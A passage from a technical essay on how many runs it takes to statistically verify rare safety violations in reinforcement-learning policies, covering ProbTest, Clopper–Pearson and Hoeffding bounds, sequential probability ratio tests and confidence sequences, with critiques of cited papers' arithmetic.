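Christensen and colleagues call this accuracy notably high, since ε = 0.05 requires only 95%. But (1 − p)^k predicts roughly the same accuracy, because p was well above the threshold for most of these policies. A policy with p = 0.012 fails a 299-run test 97% of the time, and one with p = 0.002 fails a 2,995-run test 99.8% of the time. A rate printed as 0.001 could be as high as 0.0015 before rounding, and a policy with that rate fails the 2,995-run test 99% of the time. A hundred repetitions also can't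 measure the detection rate precisely, since 99 failures in 100 are compatible with a true rate just under 95%.

The experiments show that the plug-in works on trained policies and that the policies' runs behave like independent coin tosses in these simulators. The experiments give no information about false alarms, because no policy had a violation rate clearly between zero and the threshold.

The small 4×4 lake was probably not the standard map with four holes. After 100 training episodes the agent never fell into a hole, and it took too long in only 0.2% of runs. If both results describe the same policy, it reached the goal in about 99.8% of runs. That is impossible on the standard slippery map, where the best policy succeeds only 82% of the time. Gymnasium also has no preset 7×7 map. Both sizes appear in Pierré's tutorial *Frozenlake benchmark*, which generates random boards where each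 cell is frozen with probability 0.9. A 4×4 board generated this way has only one or two holes on average. However, Pierré turned slipping off, while Christensen and colleagues describe their ice as slippery.

The results on the small lake also show that a policy can improve on one property while getting worse on another. Between 10 and 30 training episodes, the share of runs that ended in a hole fell from 53% to 1.6%, but the share that took too long rose from 1.1% to 71.5%. Falling into a hole ends the run, so an agent that has learned to avoid the holes but not to find the goal will wander until time runs out. After 50 episodes, about 0.2% of runs took too long.

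More training did not reduce violations on Cliff Walking, where the rate was 0.007 after 15,000, 20,000 and 25,000 episodes. On the large lake, the share of runs that took too long stayed between 5% and 8%. These results count against Christensen and colleagues' assumption that violations come from too little training. When the ground is slippery, some violations may be unavoidable, or this learning method may be unable to remove them. In either case, a failed test does not mean that the policy needs more training.

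All three tasks are tiny by current standards, and one run takes a fraction of a second. This makes it practical to repeat a 2,995-run test a hundred times, for a total of up to 299,500 runs. Testing a larger policy requires no more runs, but each run may take far longer. If a language-model agent takes ten minutes per task, 2,995 runs in sequence take about three weeks.

### How many runs ProbTest saves

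Christensen and colleagues write that ProbTest can need orders of magnitude fewer runs than statistical model checking or older statistical tests. They support this with two comparisons, and both contain arithmetic errors.

The first comparison is with estimating the violation probability to within 0.01 at 95% confidence. Christensen and colleagues say that this requires more than 70,000 runs, but the formula they print, the Hoeffding bound that Budde and colleagues also give, yields only 18,445. They may have confused the interval's width with its half-width, since an interval half as wide (±0.005) needs 73,778 runs. Budde and colleagues advise against the Hoeffding bound because it requires more runs than necessary. The Clopper–Pearson interval, which they recommend, needs at most 9,701 runs for ±0.01. The largest ProbTest experiments use 2,995 runs, so the saving is a factor of about three,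 or six with the Hoeffding bound, not the "order of magnitude" that Christensen and colleagues claim.

The two methods being compared also answer different questions, as Christensen and colleagues acknowledge. If both are used to check whether the failure probability is below 0.01, most of the difference disappears. ProbTest needs 299 clean runs, while the whole 95% Clopper–Pearson interval lies below 0.01 after 368. The interval needs more runs because it also guards against overestimating the failure probability. For p\* = 0.001, an estimate to within 0.01 would be useless because it could not distinguish an acceptable policy from one that fails ten times as often as allowed.

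Christensen and colleagues say the main difference between statistical model checking and ProbTest is that statistical model checking needs a model of the program. This difference is smaller than it sounds, because the procedure Budde and colleagues describe only draws sample runs from an executable model, which they treat as mostly a black box. Their statistical advice applies to any source of independent runs, including a real program.

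The second comparison is with the method of Guderlei, Mayer and colleagues (2007), in *Testing Randomized Software by Means of Statistical Hypothesis Tests*. Their test checks whether the average output of a program equals an expected value. It runs the program n times, with n above 30, and applies a t-test, a standard test for averages, with a one-in-three chance of error. It then repeats this for R rounds and takes the majority verdict. For an overall error probability ε, the number of rounds is

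$$R = 2\lceil -24\ln\varepsilon\rceil+1$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. With ε = 0.05 this gives 145 rounds of at least 31 runs, or 4,495 runs. Christensen and colleagues arrive at 4,433, which is 143 × 31, apparently because they rounded down. They then say that this is about 1,000 times more than the largest run count in their case studies. That count was 2,995, so the correct factor is 1.5.

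Even the corrected factor is of little use for comparing the two methods, partly because 145 rounds are far more than necessary. The formula that gives this number comes from a loose bound. If each round has a one-in-three chance of error, an exact binomial calculation shows that a majority vote over 23 rounds is wrong less than 5% of the time, so only 713 runs would be needed.

Rounds of 31 runs are far too short for rare violations. The t-test requires roughly normally distributed averages, but if the violation probability is 0.01, 73% of rounds contain no violation at all. The outputs in such a round are identical, so their standard deviation is zero and the t-test divides by zero. Guderlei and colleagues designed the test for outputs such as the average number of cells in a random pattern. They used 501 rounds in their experiments and estimated that a stable result takes about 250,000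 program runs or more. Because it compares averages, the test is a poor benchmark for a method that looks for a single rare event.

### An old count in a new tool

ProbTest's run count and stopping rule also appeared in software verification twenty years earlier, in *Monte Carlo model checking* (2005). The paper describes an algorithm called MC² that looks for violations of a formal requirement by taking random walks through a model of a system. In the notation used above, it takes up to ln ε / ln(1 − p\*) walks and stops at the first violation, which it returns as evidence. If it finds none, it reports that a further search would find one with probability below ε, assuming that violations have probability p\* or more. The main difference is that MC² needs a finite-state model, while ProbTest runs the program itself.

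Christensen and colleagues contribute a way to compute the number of runs automatically. A developer can take an existing unit test, state how rare a violation the test has to catch, and get the required number of repetitions without knowing any statistics.

Computing the number of runs automatically is useful because testers can easily choose it badly by hand. PyPI's *pytest-repeated*, a more flexible plug-in for statistical tests that can tolerate some failures, leaves the choice to the tester. One example in its documentation uses ten runs to check, with 95% confidence, that code succeeds at least 90% of the time. Code with a success rate of exactly 90% has a 35% chance of succeeding in all ten runs, so even ten successes are too weak as evidence, and flawless code could not pass. ProbTest would use 29 runs for the same requirement.

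## Tolerating some failures and estimating the violation probability

Clean tests produce false alarms because a single violation fails the policy, but shows only that p is above zero, not that it is above p\*. The 299-run test for p\* = 0.01 fails a policy with p = 0.005 78% of the time and one with p = 0.001 26% of the time. If the test is extended to 598 runs, the policy with p = 0.001 fails 45% of the time.

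A test that allows no violations can keep both kinds of error at 5% only if the acceptable violation probability is far below the threshold. To have a 95% chance of passing 299 runs, a policy needs a violation probability of at most 0.00017, which is 58 times lower than the threshold of 0.01. Testers who would accept a higher probability than 0.00017 need a rule that allows a few violations.

### An acceptance rule with two error probabilities

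The tester still chooses p\* and ε, and now adds two more numbers. The first, p₀, is a violation probability that the tester is happy to accept. The second, β, is the largest tolerable chance of failing a policy whose violation probability is p₀. The rule is to carry out k runs and pass the policy if at most c of them violate the property. The binomial distribution gives

$$P(\text{pass}) = \sum_{j=0}^{c}\binom{k}{j}p^{j}(1-p)^{k-j}$$

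This must be at most ε when p = p\* and at least 1 − β when p = p₀. A short search finds k and c, which have no simple formula. The search starts with c = 0 and finds the smallest k that meets the first condition. If that k fails the second condition, the search raises c by one and finds the smallest k again.

Suppose that 0.001 is acceptable, 0.01 is not, and both errors may be at most 5%:

| Violations allowed (c) | Runs needed (k) | Chance that p = 0.001 fails |
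|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 26% |
| 1 | 473 | 8.2% |
| 2 | 628 | 2.6% |
| 3 | 773 | 0.8% |

The search stops at 628 runs and two allowed violations. A policy with p = 0.01 has a 0.2% chance of no violations in 628 runs, a 1.2% chance of one and a 3.6% chance of two, so it passes 4.98% of the time. The rule takes about twice as many runs as the clean test and gives a tenth as many false alarms.

It promises nothing about policies between p₀ and p\*, a range that statisticians call the indifference region:

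| True p | Fails 299 runs, none allowed | Fails 628 runs, two allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 26% | 2.6% |
| 0.002 | 45% | 13% |
| 0.005 | 78% | 61% |
| 0.01 | 95% | 95% |
| 0.02 | 99.8% | 99.97% |

A policy with p = 0.005 meets the 1% requirement but still fails the test more often than it passes. Avoiding this requires moving p₀ closer to p\*, which rapidly increases the number of runs needed.

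### Why policies near the threshold are expensive

In 628 runs, a policy with p = 0.001 produces 0.6 violations on average and one with p = 0.01 produces 6.3, so a cut-off at two separates them well. A policy with p = 0.009 produces 5.7 on average, and no cut-off can reliably separate it from the policy with p = 0.01, because either count easily varies by two or three from one test to the next.

More runs help because the expected difference between the two counts grows in proportion to k, while the scatter grows only with the square root of k. For large counts, the normal approximation turns this into a formula:

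$$k \approx \left(\frac{z_{\varepsilon}\sqrt{p^{*}(1-p^{*})}+z_{\beta}\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)}}{p^{*}-p_0}\right)^{2}$$

Here z is the number of standard deviations that a normal variable exceeds with the given probability, which is 1.645 for 5%. The gap between the two violation probabilities is squared, so halving it takes roughly four times as many runs. With p\* = 0.01 and both errors at 5%, the rules are:

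| Acceptable p₀ | Runs | Violations allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 628 | 2 |
| 0.002 | 913 | 4 |
| 0.005 | about 3,100 | 22 |
| 0.008 | about 24,000 | about 215 |
| 0.009 | about 102,000 | about 965 |

The runs in the last two rows are worth doing only if the difference between a violation probability of 0.9% and one of 1% matters. Training a better policy often takes less work, since one with p = 0.001 will easily pass the 628-run test.

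### The Clopper–Pearson interval

A tester who has finished k runs and seen x violations can do the same calculation backwards. The Clopper–Pearson upper limit is the value of p at which x or fewer violations would have had a probability of exactly ε:

$$\sum_{j=0}^{x}\binom{k}{j}p_{\max}^{\,j}(1-p_{\max})^{k-j}=\varepsilon$$

When x = 0, the upper limit is the clean-test bound, 1 − ε^(1/k). For other values of x, software computes it as the 1 − ε quantile of a beta distribution with parameters x + 1 and k − x. After two violations in 628 runs, the 95% upper limit is just under 0.01. A test passes the acceptance rule exactly when its upper limit is no higher than p\*.

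The lower limit is calculated the same way, but from the probability of x or more violations. A two-sided interval assigns half of ε to each limit. For two violations in 628 runs, the 95% interval is 0.0004 to 0.0115. Its upper limit exceeds 0.01 because the error probability on that side is only 2.5%, so a tester who only needs to rule out high values of p should use the one-sided upper limit.

Statisticians often call this method "exact". *What Are the Odds?* (Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft, 2024) points out that the name is slightly misleading, because the interval often has a higher chance of containing the true value than the stated confidence level. The number of violations is always a whole number, so the error rate usually cannot be exactly 5%, and the method keeps it below 5% instead.

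GS and colleagues use the one-sided limit to calculate how many runs it takes to show that p is at most 0.05 with 90% confidence, given the number of failures observed:

| Failures observed | Minimum runs | Observed failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45 | 0% |
| 1 | 77 | 1.3% |
| 2 | 105 | 1.9% |
| 3 | 132 | 2.3% |
| 5 | 184 | 2.7% |
| 10 | 306 | 3.3% |
| 20 | 538 | 3.7% |
| 50 | 1,202 | 4.2% |
| 100 | 2,275 | 4.4% |

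Allowing one failure instead of none adds 32 runs to the number required. Between 50 and 100 allowed failures, each additional one adds about 21 runs. The increase per failure approaches 20 runs because a policy at the threshold fails once in 20 runs on average.

The tests in the table limit the chance of passing a bad policy, but they can still reject an acceptable one. A policy with p = 0.02 passes the 45-run test 40% of the time and the 306-run test, which allows ten failures, about 95% of the time. A tester who expects a failure rate near 2% should therefore plan for 306 runs from the start.

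Each row of the table is valid only for a run count fixed in advance. Starting with 45 runs and moving down the table after each failure gives the policy extra chances to pass. GS and colleagues recommend something close to this, adding runs only while a pass still looks feasible. A policy with p = 0.05 has a 9.9% chance of passing the 45-run test. Extending the test to 77 runs after a single failure raises the policy's total chance of passing to 14.5%, and every further extension adds to that. Sequential methods correct for these extra chances.

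### Twelve policies and 10,000 runs each

GS and colleagues have in mind policies supplied by vendors, such as the radio-network controllers that a telecom operator buys from several companies. They tried their procedure on simulated robots from Safety Gymnasium, a set of practice environments that measure unsafe behaviour. In one task, a four-legged robot has to walk within a speed limit. In the other two, a car or a point-shaped robot has to reach a goal. For each task, they trained one policy with each of four algorithms. PPO and TRPO are standard algorithms that pursue only reward, while PPO-Lag and TRPO-Lag also penalise unsafe behaviour during training.

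For their combined definition of a failure, they set the limit on a run's total safety cost at 100. Each policy completed 10,000 runs without added noise, and passed if the Clopper–Pearson upper limit on its failure probability was at most 5%:

| Robot | Algorithm | Failed the task | Exceeded the cost limit | Either | Upper limit | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | PPO | 15.6% | 97.5% | 99.1% | 99.3% | Fail |
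| Walker | PPO-Lag | 1.6% | 79.7% | 80.9% | 81.8% | Fail |
| Walker | TRPO | 1.5% | 99.8% | 99.9% | 99.9% | Fail |
| Walker | TRPO-Lag | 0.8% | 0.0% | 0.8% | 1.0% | Pass |
| Car | PPO | 0.0% | 19.5% | 19.5% | 20.4% | Fail |
| Car | PPO-Lag | 10.1% | 3.7% | 13.7% | 14.5% | Fail |
| Car | TRPO | 0.0% | 19.7% | 19.7% | 20.6% | Fail |
| Car | TRPO-Lag | 1.6% | 3.0% | 4.6% | 5.1% | Fail |
| Point | PPO | 0.0% | 10.6% | 10.6% | 11.3% | Fail |
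| Point | PPO-Lag | 5.8% | 2.0% | 7.8% | 8.4% | Fail |
| Point | TRPO | 0.0% | 12.3% | 12.3% | 13.1% | Fail |
| Point | TRPO-Lag | 0.8% | 2.1% | 2.9% | 3.3% | Pass |

Two of the twelve policies passed. Nine would have passed if only task failures had counted, and five if only safety costs had counted. The definition of a failure mattered much more here than the number of runs. With 306 runs and ten allowed failures, ten of the twelve policies would almost certainly have had the same result.

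The car trained with TRPO-Lag, one of the other two, failed 460 of its 10,000 runs. That is below 5%, but its upper limit was 5.1%. This limit used an error probability of about 0.011, because the total of 0.1 was divided among nine noise settings. Testing the noise-free setting alone, with the full 0.1, would have given an upper limit of about 4.9%, and the policy would have passed.

Chance also matters this close to the threshold. GS and colleagues ran the same car policy twice more in unchanged conditions, as baselines for other experiments, and it failed 481 and 459 times in 10,000 runs each. In one of their noise settings it failed 444 times and passed, but a difference of 16 failures could easily arise by chance. If the true failure rate is 4.6%, a test with this error probability would need about 37,000 runs to pass the policy 90% of the time.

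"Fail" therefore covers two different results in this table. The walker trained with PPO certainly exceeds the 5% limit, while the car trained with TRPO-Lag probably meets it, but this has not been proved. Budde and colleagues describe a test that distinguishes these cases. The answer is yes if the whole confidence interval lies below the threshold, no if the whole interval lies above it, and unknown if the threshold falls inside. A buyer might reject the walker's policy and pay for more testing of the car's.

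GS and colleagues trained each of the four algorithms only once per task, always with seed 0, so their results describe twelve individual policies rather than the algorithms in general. TRPO-Lag did best on all three robots, which suggests that it may be the better algorithm, but we don't know whether it would produce a passing walker with seed 1.

### Estimating p to within a fixed distance

Some testers want to report p itself, for example to compare suppliers or calculate an insurance premium. Estimating p to within 0.01 at 95% confidence takes 18,445 runs under the Hoeffding bound, nearly twice the maximum of 9,701 under the Clopper–Pearson interval. The Hoeffding bound for yes-or-no results is also named after Okamoto, who proved it in 1959. Hoeffding's later inequality extends it to any quantity with known limits.

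The Okamoto bound needs more runs than Clopper–Pearson because it uses a simple exponential limit on the chance of a large error, whereas Clopper–Pearson uses the exact binomial probabilities. The difference shrinks at higher confidence levels, from 1.9 times as many runs to about 1.4 times at 99.9%.

The 9,701 runs are a worst case. Meggendorfer and colleagues prove that the Clopper–Pearson interval is widest when exactly half the runs are violations, so a tester can calculate a sufficient number of runs without knowing p. When p is small, the same number of runs gives a much narrower interval. If 97 of 9,701 runs violate the property, the Clopper–Pearson interval is about 0.8% to 1.2%. The Okamoto interval has the same width whatever the result, and here it is 0 to 2.4%.

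The Hoeffding and Clopper–Pearson intervals differ noticeably when there are few runs. Meggendorfer and colleagues give the example of a possibly biased die that shows no ones in five throws. At 90% confidence, the Hoeffding interval for the probability of a one is 0 to 0.55, while the Clopper–Pearson interval is 0 to 0.45.

The Okamoto bound remains common in proofs, where a short formula is more useful than a tight one. *RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) trains agents with a safeguard that replaces an action if it is too likely to lead to a violation. One version estimates that risk by simulating paths through a learned model of the environment, and the proof uses the Okamoto bound to set the number of paths. Suppose an episode has 100 steps and a total allowed risk of 1%, divided equally, so each step may carry a risk of 0.0001. Estimating a step's risk to within 0.00005 at 95%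 confidence would take about 738 million simulated paths, compared with 29,956 for a clean test with p\* = 0.0001.

There are practical ways to avoid this. Goodall and Belardinelli say that an equal division of the risk is typically too conservative, and their method can also calculate the risk from the learned model without sampling. But the example shows that a fixed distance is poorly suited to rare events, since the number of runs grows with the inverse square of that distance.

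### Why textbook intervals fail near 0 and 1

The interval in most introductory textbooks, also called the Wald interval, takes the observed rate p̂ = x/k and adds and subtracts a multiple of its estimated standard deviation:

$$\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{k}}$$

The normal-approximation interval assumes that the observed violation rate is roughly normally distributed. When violations are rare, the distribution is lopsided and has only a few possible values near zero. The estimated standard deviation is also too small whenever the tester happens to see fewer violations than expected. After a test with no violations it is exactly zero, so the interval shrinks to a single point and appears to prove that p = 0.

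For 299 runs, the three methods give these 95% intervals:

| Violations | Textbook normal | Okamoto | Clopper–Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 0 | 0 to 7.9% | 0 to 1.2% |
| 1 | 0 to 0.99% | 0 to 8.2% | 0.01% to 1.8% |
| 3 | 0 to 2.1% | 0 to 8.9% | 0.2% to 2.9% |

After one violation in 299 runs, the upper end of the normal interval is just below 1%, which a tester could easily mistake for proof that the policy meets a 1% requirement. A policy with p = 0.01 has a 20% chance of producing zero or one violation in 299 runs, and in both cases the interval lies entirely below the true value, understating the risk. For this policy, the nominal 95% interval contains the true p only about 80% of the time.

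Budde and colleagues call a method sound if its intervals contain the true value at least as often as stated for every possible p. Many popular methods achieve this only on average over all values of p. This matters for safety testing because these methods tend to fall short when p is near zero, as it should be for a good policy. The unsound methods include the Wald, Wilson, Agresti–Coull, arcsine and logit intervals.

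Meggendorfer and colleagues listed the Wilson interval with a continuity correction, which adjusts for counts being whole numbers, among the methods that always achieve their stated confidence. Budde and colleagues, who include the same three researchers, later classed it as unsound because its actual confidence falls slightly below the stated level when that level is high and p is close to 0 or 1. Clopper–Pearson always achieves its stated confidence, and Budde and colleagues recommend it both for a fixed number of runs and for a fixed interval width.

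The choice of interval method matters even to people who never calculate an interval, because they rely on their software's default. Budde and colleagues checked the default methods of the statistical model checkers they knew of. Of the eight tools that estimate a probability from a fixed number of runs, five used a sound method, and three of those five used the inefficient Okamoto bound. Of the ten that keep sampling until the interval is narrow enough, only two used a sound method.

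### Average reward depends on the possible range

Violations are yes-or-no results, so a single run can change the count by at most one. Rewards and costs have no such natural limit. If an average depends on a rare, very large value, a tester who has not seen that value cannot know it is missing. Budde and colleagues give an example in which a very large reward occurs about once in a thousand runs. In 500 runs there is a 61% chance of never seeing it, and the 95% normal interval contained the true average only about 39% of the time.

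That example is deliberately extreme. They also tested the normal interval on 44 standard verification problems, computing 5,000 intervals per problem from 1,000 runs each. Coverage averaged 94.6%, close to the nominal 95%, but was significantly too low on ten of the problems and fell to 90.8% on the worst.

Hoeffding's inequality avoids such errors if the tester knows that every run's reward lies between two limits, a and b. With probability at least 1 − ε, the true average is no lower than

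$$\text{observed average}-(b-a)\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\varepsilon)}{2k}}$$

The margin is proportional to the possible range b − a, even if every observed reward falls in a small part of that range. The point robot trained with TRPO-Lag earned an average reward of 21.72 over 10,000 noise-free runs, and GS and colleagues report a lower bound of −278.27. With their error probability of 0.1/9, the square root is 0.015, so the margin of 300 implies an assumed range of 20,000.

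A bound this low is useless for judging the policy, because a robot with an average reward of zero would have a lower bound of −300, hardly different from −278. Reducing the margin from 300 points to one would take 90,000 times as many runs, or 900 million. The same margin is acceptable for the walker, because its average reward was 2,863 and the lower bound of 2,563 still shows that it walks well.

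The lower bound applies to the average reward, and single runs can fall far below it, although GS and colleagues describe it as the minimum reward that the agent would receive.

Narrowing the range b − a shrinks the margin more than adding runs does. Reducing it from 20,000 to 200 would cut the margin from 300 points to 3 with no new runs. But the limits have to come from the rules of the environment, for example the largest reward per step multiplied by the maximum number of steps. The highest and lowest rewards seen in the test are not valid limits, because the range must also cover rewards that the test did not happen to produce.

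### The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz alternative

Hoeffding's inequality uses only the average of the observed rewards. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, or DKW, uses their whole distribution. Let F(x) be the true probability that a run's reward is at most x, and F̂(x) the share of the k observed runs for which this holds. The inequality limits the largest gap between the two anywhere on the scale:

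$$P\Big(\sup_x|\hat F(x)-F(x)|>w\Big)\le 2e^{-2kw^{2}}$$

With 10,000 runs and ε = 0.05, w is 0.0136. The true share of runs below any given reward is then within 1.36 percentage points of the observed share, for all possible rewards at once.

To get a lower bound on the average, the tester assumes the worst distribution that this allows. In that distribution, the best 1.36% of the runs would have earned the lowest possible reward, a, so the tester replaces the 136 highest rewards with a and recalculates the average. For an upper bound, the tester replaces the 136 lowest rewards with the highest possible reward, b.

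The lower bound no longer depends on b. Suppose the tester of the point robot can prove that no run earns less than −100, but has no good upper limit. With the same error probability as before, w is 0.016. If the best 1.6% of runs averaged a reward of 30, replacing them with −100 would lower the average from 21.7 to about 19.6. Hoeffding's inequality could not use the known lower limit in this way, because a loose upper limit would keep the range large.

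Budde and colleagues show that the DKW interval always lies inside the two-sided Hoeffding interval and can be half as wide. The gain is largest when the rewards are close together and far from both limits, and it disappears when every reward equals a or b. On their 44 problems, with 500,000 runs each, the Hoeffding intervals were on average 1.72 times as wide as the DKW intervals. But before the test, the tester has to plan for the worst case, in which the two methods give the same interval. Budde and colleagues therefore recommend DKW when the number of runs is fixed, and Hoeffding's inequality when the width of the interval is fixed.

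If rewards cannot be negative but have no known upper limit, DKW still gives a valid lower bound on the true average by replacing the highest rewards with zero. The bound approaches the true average as the number of runs grows. In the experiments by Budde and colleagues, ten times as many runs reduced the distance between the two by a factor of 2.6 on average. An upper bound requires further knowledge of the system.

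To show that the average safety cost is low, a tester needs an upper bound on the cost of a single run, and that bound is missing. Turning the cost into a yes-or-no property, such as "the total cost is at most 100", removes the need for it. The same 10,000 runs that gave the point robot a reward bound of −278 also showed that it fails in at most 3.3% of runs.

However, the property does not reflect how far a run exceeds the cost limit, and the choice of limit can determine whether the policy passes. GS and colleagues repeated their analysis of the walker trained with TRPO-Lag for several cost limits. The upper bound on its failure probability, averaged over nine settings with small disturbances, was 3% with a cost limit of 100, 38% with a limit of 50 and 80% with a limit of 25.

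## Stopping early without losing the guarantee

A 299-run clean test has an error probability of 5% only if the tester sets the rule before seeing any results. In practice, many testers decide when to end a test based on its results, which is called optional stopping. They stop when the results look good and add runs when they don't. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026), a paper on certifying language-model agents, gives the example of a team that watches a reliability dashboard and stops the first time it looks good. Only some forms of optional stopping invalidate the guarantee.

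### Repeating a test until it passes

A policy that violates a property in exactly 1% of its runs has a 5.0% chance of passing a test that requires 299 clean runs in a row. If the tester blames each failure on a glitch and tries again, the chance of passing at least once rises to 9.7% after two attempts and 40% after ten. A tester who never gives up will certainly see the policy pass, after about 1,900 runs on average. A report that mentions only the last 299 runs would look the same as a report of a genuine pass. A team that restarts the count after every attempted fix faces the same risk if its fixes do nothing.

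Stopping a clean test at its first violation doesn't make a bad policy more likely to pass, because the policy has already failed and further runs could not change that. With p = 0.01, it shortens the test from 299 runs to 95 on average. However, stopping early biases the estimate of p. If the tester divides violations by completed runs, the result averages about 4.6% for this policy rather than 1%, because early violations produce very high rates.

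A tester can also stop a clean test early and make a weaker claim. After 150 clean runs, the 95% upper limit on p is 2.0%, and this limit holds whatever the reason for stopping. A policy with a higher p would have less than a 5% chance of completing its first 150 runs without a violation.

### Adding runs after a near miss

The advice of GS and colleagues to add runs while a pass still looks feasible gives a bad policy similar extra chances. If a tester moves down their table of minimum run counts (for p\* = 0.05 and ε = 0.1) after each disappointing result, the error probability grows with each row:

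| Runs so far | Failures allowed | Chance that a policy with p = 0.05 has passed by now |
|---|---|---|
| 45 | 0 | 9.9% |
| 77 | 1 | 14.5% |
| 105 | 2 | 17.6% |
| 132 | 3 | 19.9% |
| 184 | 5 | 22.5% |

By the fourth row, the error probability is twice the stated value. With enough further rows, the policy would be certain to pass, because random fluctuations eventually carry the observed failure rate below any limit of this kind. This does not affect the results GS and colleagues report for their own robots, because they always used 10,000 runs.

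A tester who plans 306 runs and allows ten failures can stop at the eleventh failure without weakening the guarantee, because the policy can no longer pass. If the tester wants to check the results several times and be able to pass the policy at any of those checks, the error probability has to be divided among them. Dividing a 10% error probability equally among five planned checks leaves 2% for each, so passing the policy at the first check requires 77 runs without a failure instead of 45.

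### Wald's sequential probability ratio test

Abraham Wald published a more efficient solution in 1945. His sequential probability ratio test, or SPRT, compares the acceptable p₀ with the threshold p\* after every run. As in a fixed acceptance rule, ε limits the chance of passing a policy at p\* and β the chance of failing one at p₀. After k runs with x violations, the likelihood ratio is

$$L=\left(\frac{p^{*}}{p_0}\right)^{x}\left(\frac{1-p^{*}}{1-p_0}\right)^{k-x}$$

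It measures how much more probable these results are if p = p\* than if p = p₀. The tester continues while L lies between two boundaries:

- if L ≥ (1 − ε)/β, the policy fails;
- if L ≤ ε/(1 − β), the policy passes.

With p₀ = 0.001, p\* = 0.01 and both error rates at 5%, the boundaries are 19 and 1/19. Each violation multiplies L by 10, and each clean run multiplies it by 0.99/0.999, or about 0.991. If there are no violations, L falls below 1/19 after 326 runs and the policy passes. One violation cancels about 254 clean runs, so a policy with a single violation needs 581 runs to pass. The policy fails if a second violation comes within the first 185 runs, because L then rises above 19.

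The error guarantee follows from the boundaries. Every sequence of results that ends in a pass is at most 1/19 as probable with p = 0.01 as with p = 0.001, so the total chance that the bad policy passes is at most 1/19, or 5.3%. This argument doesn't depend on when the test stops.

Wald's boundaries are slightly too generous. In this example, the bad policy passes about 5.1% of the time, while the acceptable policy fails only about 2.3% of the time. Legay and Viswanathan (2009), in *Simulation + Hypothesis Testing for Solving the Probabilistic Model Checking Problem*, explain that the boundaries guarantee only that the two error rates add up to no more than the sum of the stated rates. They add that, in practice, each error rate usually stays within its stated limit. In one of their simulations, with stated errors of 20% and 10%, the observed errors were 17.5% and 8.2%. A tester who needs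 a strict 5% can lower the passing boundary from 1/19 to 1/20, which raises the number of clean runs needed from 326 to 332.

### How long the sequential test takes

The fixed rule for the same requirement takes 628 runs and allows two violations. For a fair comparison, suppose its tester stops at the third violation, which is harmless. The average run counts are then roughly:

| True p | Chance of failing the SPRT | Average runs, SPRT | Average runs, fixed rule |
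|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 326 | 628 |
| 0.001 | 2.3% | 415 | 625 |
| 0.002 | 11% | 495 | 605 |
| 0.005 | 62% | 485 | 475 |
| 0.01 | 95% | 250 | 295 |
| 0.02 | 99.9% | 105 | 150 |

Good policies benefit most from the SPRT, because the fixed rule can stop early only when it fails a policy. A flawless policy passes the SPRT with only 27 more runs than the 299 in a clean test. The extra runs make it possible for a policy to pass the SPRT even after a violation.

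When p lies between the two thresholds, the likelihood ratio has no strong tendency to rise or fall, so the test takes longest. In this example, the average length peaks at about 540 runs when p is near 0.0035. The test still ends eventually, but neither error guarantee covers the verdict, so Budde and colleagues consider the SPRT sound only for users who accept wrong answers in this range. A single test has no maximum length unless the tester sets one. If every unfinished test then counts as a failure, the limit adds only false alarms.

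Wald and Wolfowitz proved that no other test with the same two error probabilities needs fewer runs on average than the SPRT when p equals p₀ or p\*. The theorem does not cover the values in between, and at p = 0.005 the fixed rule needs about as many runs as the SPRT.

Statistical model checkers have traditionally used the SPRT for yes-or-no properties, according to *Statistical Verification of Quantitative Hyperproperties* (2026). Legay and Viswanathan report these run counts with both errors at 2%:

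| Gap between the two thresholds | Runs |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 55 |
| 0.05 | 106 |
| 0.02 | 228 |
| 0.01 | 627 |
| 0.005 | 1,056 |

Making the gap twenty times narrower increased the number of runs about nineteen times, compared with the four hundred times that would be expected under a fixed rule. This is expected when the true probability is well away from both thresholds.

They also analysed how often the internal state overflows in a circuit that converts analogue signals to digital ones. They searched for the highest threshold that the circuit would meet, using the SPRT with errors of 0.1% and thresholds 0.02 apart. The search took 416 runs for weak input signals, which never caused an overflow, and 17,815 for a stronger signal that caused one in about 64% of runs. Such a search moves the threshold towards the true probability, where the test needs the most runs.

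### Intervals that hold at every moment

The SPRT gives a verdict about two chosen values but no estimate of p. A tester who wants an estimate that stays valid throughout the test needs a confidence sequence, a series of intervals C₁, C₂, C₃ and so on, one for each number of runs, with

$$P(p\in C_k\text{ for every }k\ge 1)\ge 1-\varepsilon$$

An ordinary confidence interval has a weaker guarantee, which holds for each k separately. Each of a hundred intervals may have a 95% chance of being right, while the chance that all hundred are right is much lower. A confidence sequence limits the chance that any of its intervals is wrong, so the tester can stop at any point and use the current interval.

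**Dividing ε over a grid of checks.** The simplest construction uses ordinary intervals at a planned series of checks and gives each check a share of the error probability. The shares must add up to no more than ε, even if there are infinitely many checks. One choice gives check number i the share 6ε/(π²i²). With p\* = 0.01, ε = 0.05 and a doubling number of runs, the passing rule becomes:

| Runs | Share of ε | Violations allowed |
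|---|---|---|
| 348 | 3.04% | 0 |
| 696 | 0.76% | 1 |
| 1,392 | 0.34% | 4 |

The tester can keep doubling the number of runs indefinitely, and a policy with p = 0.01 still has at most a 5% chance of ever passing. But if the checks are evenly spaced and each gets half the previous check's share of the 5%, the intervals never shrink to a point, because the shares fall too quickly for the additional runs to compensate.

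**Stitching.** A grid gives new information only at the checks. Stitching divides the test into stretches of growing length, gives each stretch a share of ε and uses a stronger inequality to cover every run within it. The resulting width is roughly proportional to

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln\ln k+\ln(1/\varepsilon)}{k}}$$

The only addition is the double logarithm, which is just 2.6 at a million runs, but the details are easy to get wrong. *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a stitched bound to decide when to stop sampling a model's answers, but in its formula the share of the i-th doubling shrinks only like 1/i, so the shares add up to infinity. If p = 0.5, the intervals are certain to miss the true value at some point, though possibly after an enormous number of runs. The mistake matters much less for small p, because the results vary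 less than the formula assumes.

**Betting.** Imagine a gambler who starts with one coin and bets against the claim that p is at least p\*. Each run multiplies the gambler's money by

$$1+\lambda\,(p^{*}-X)$$

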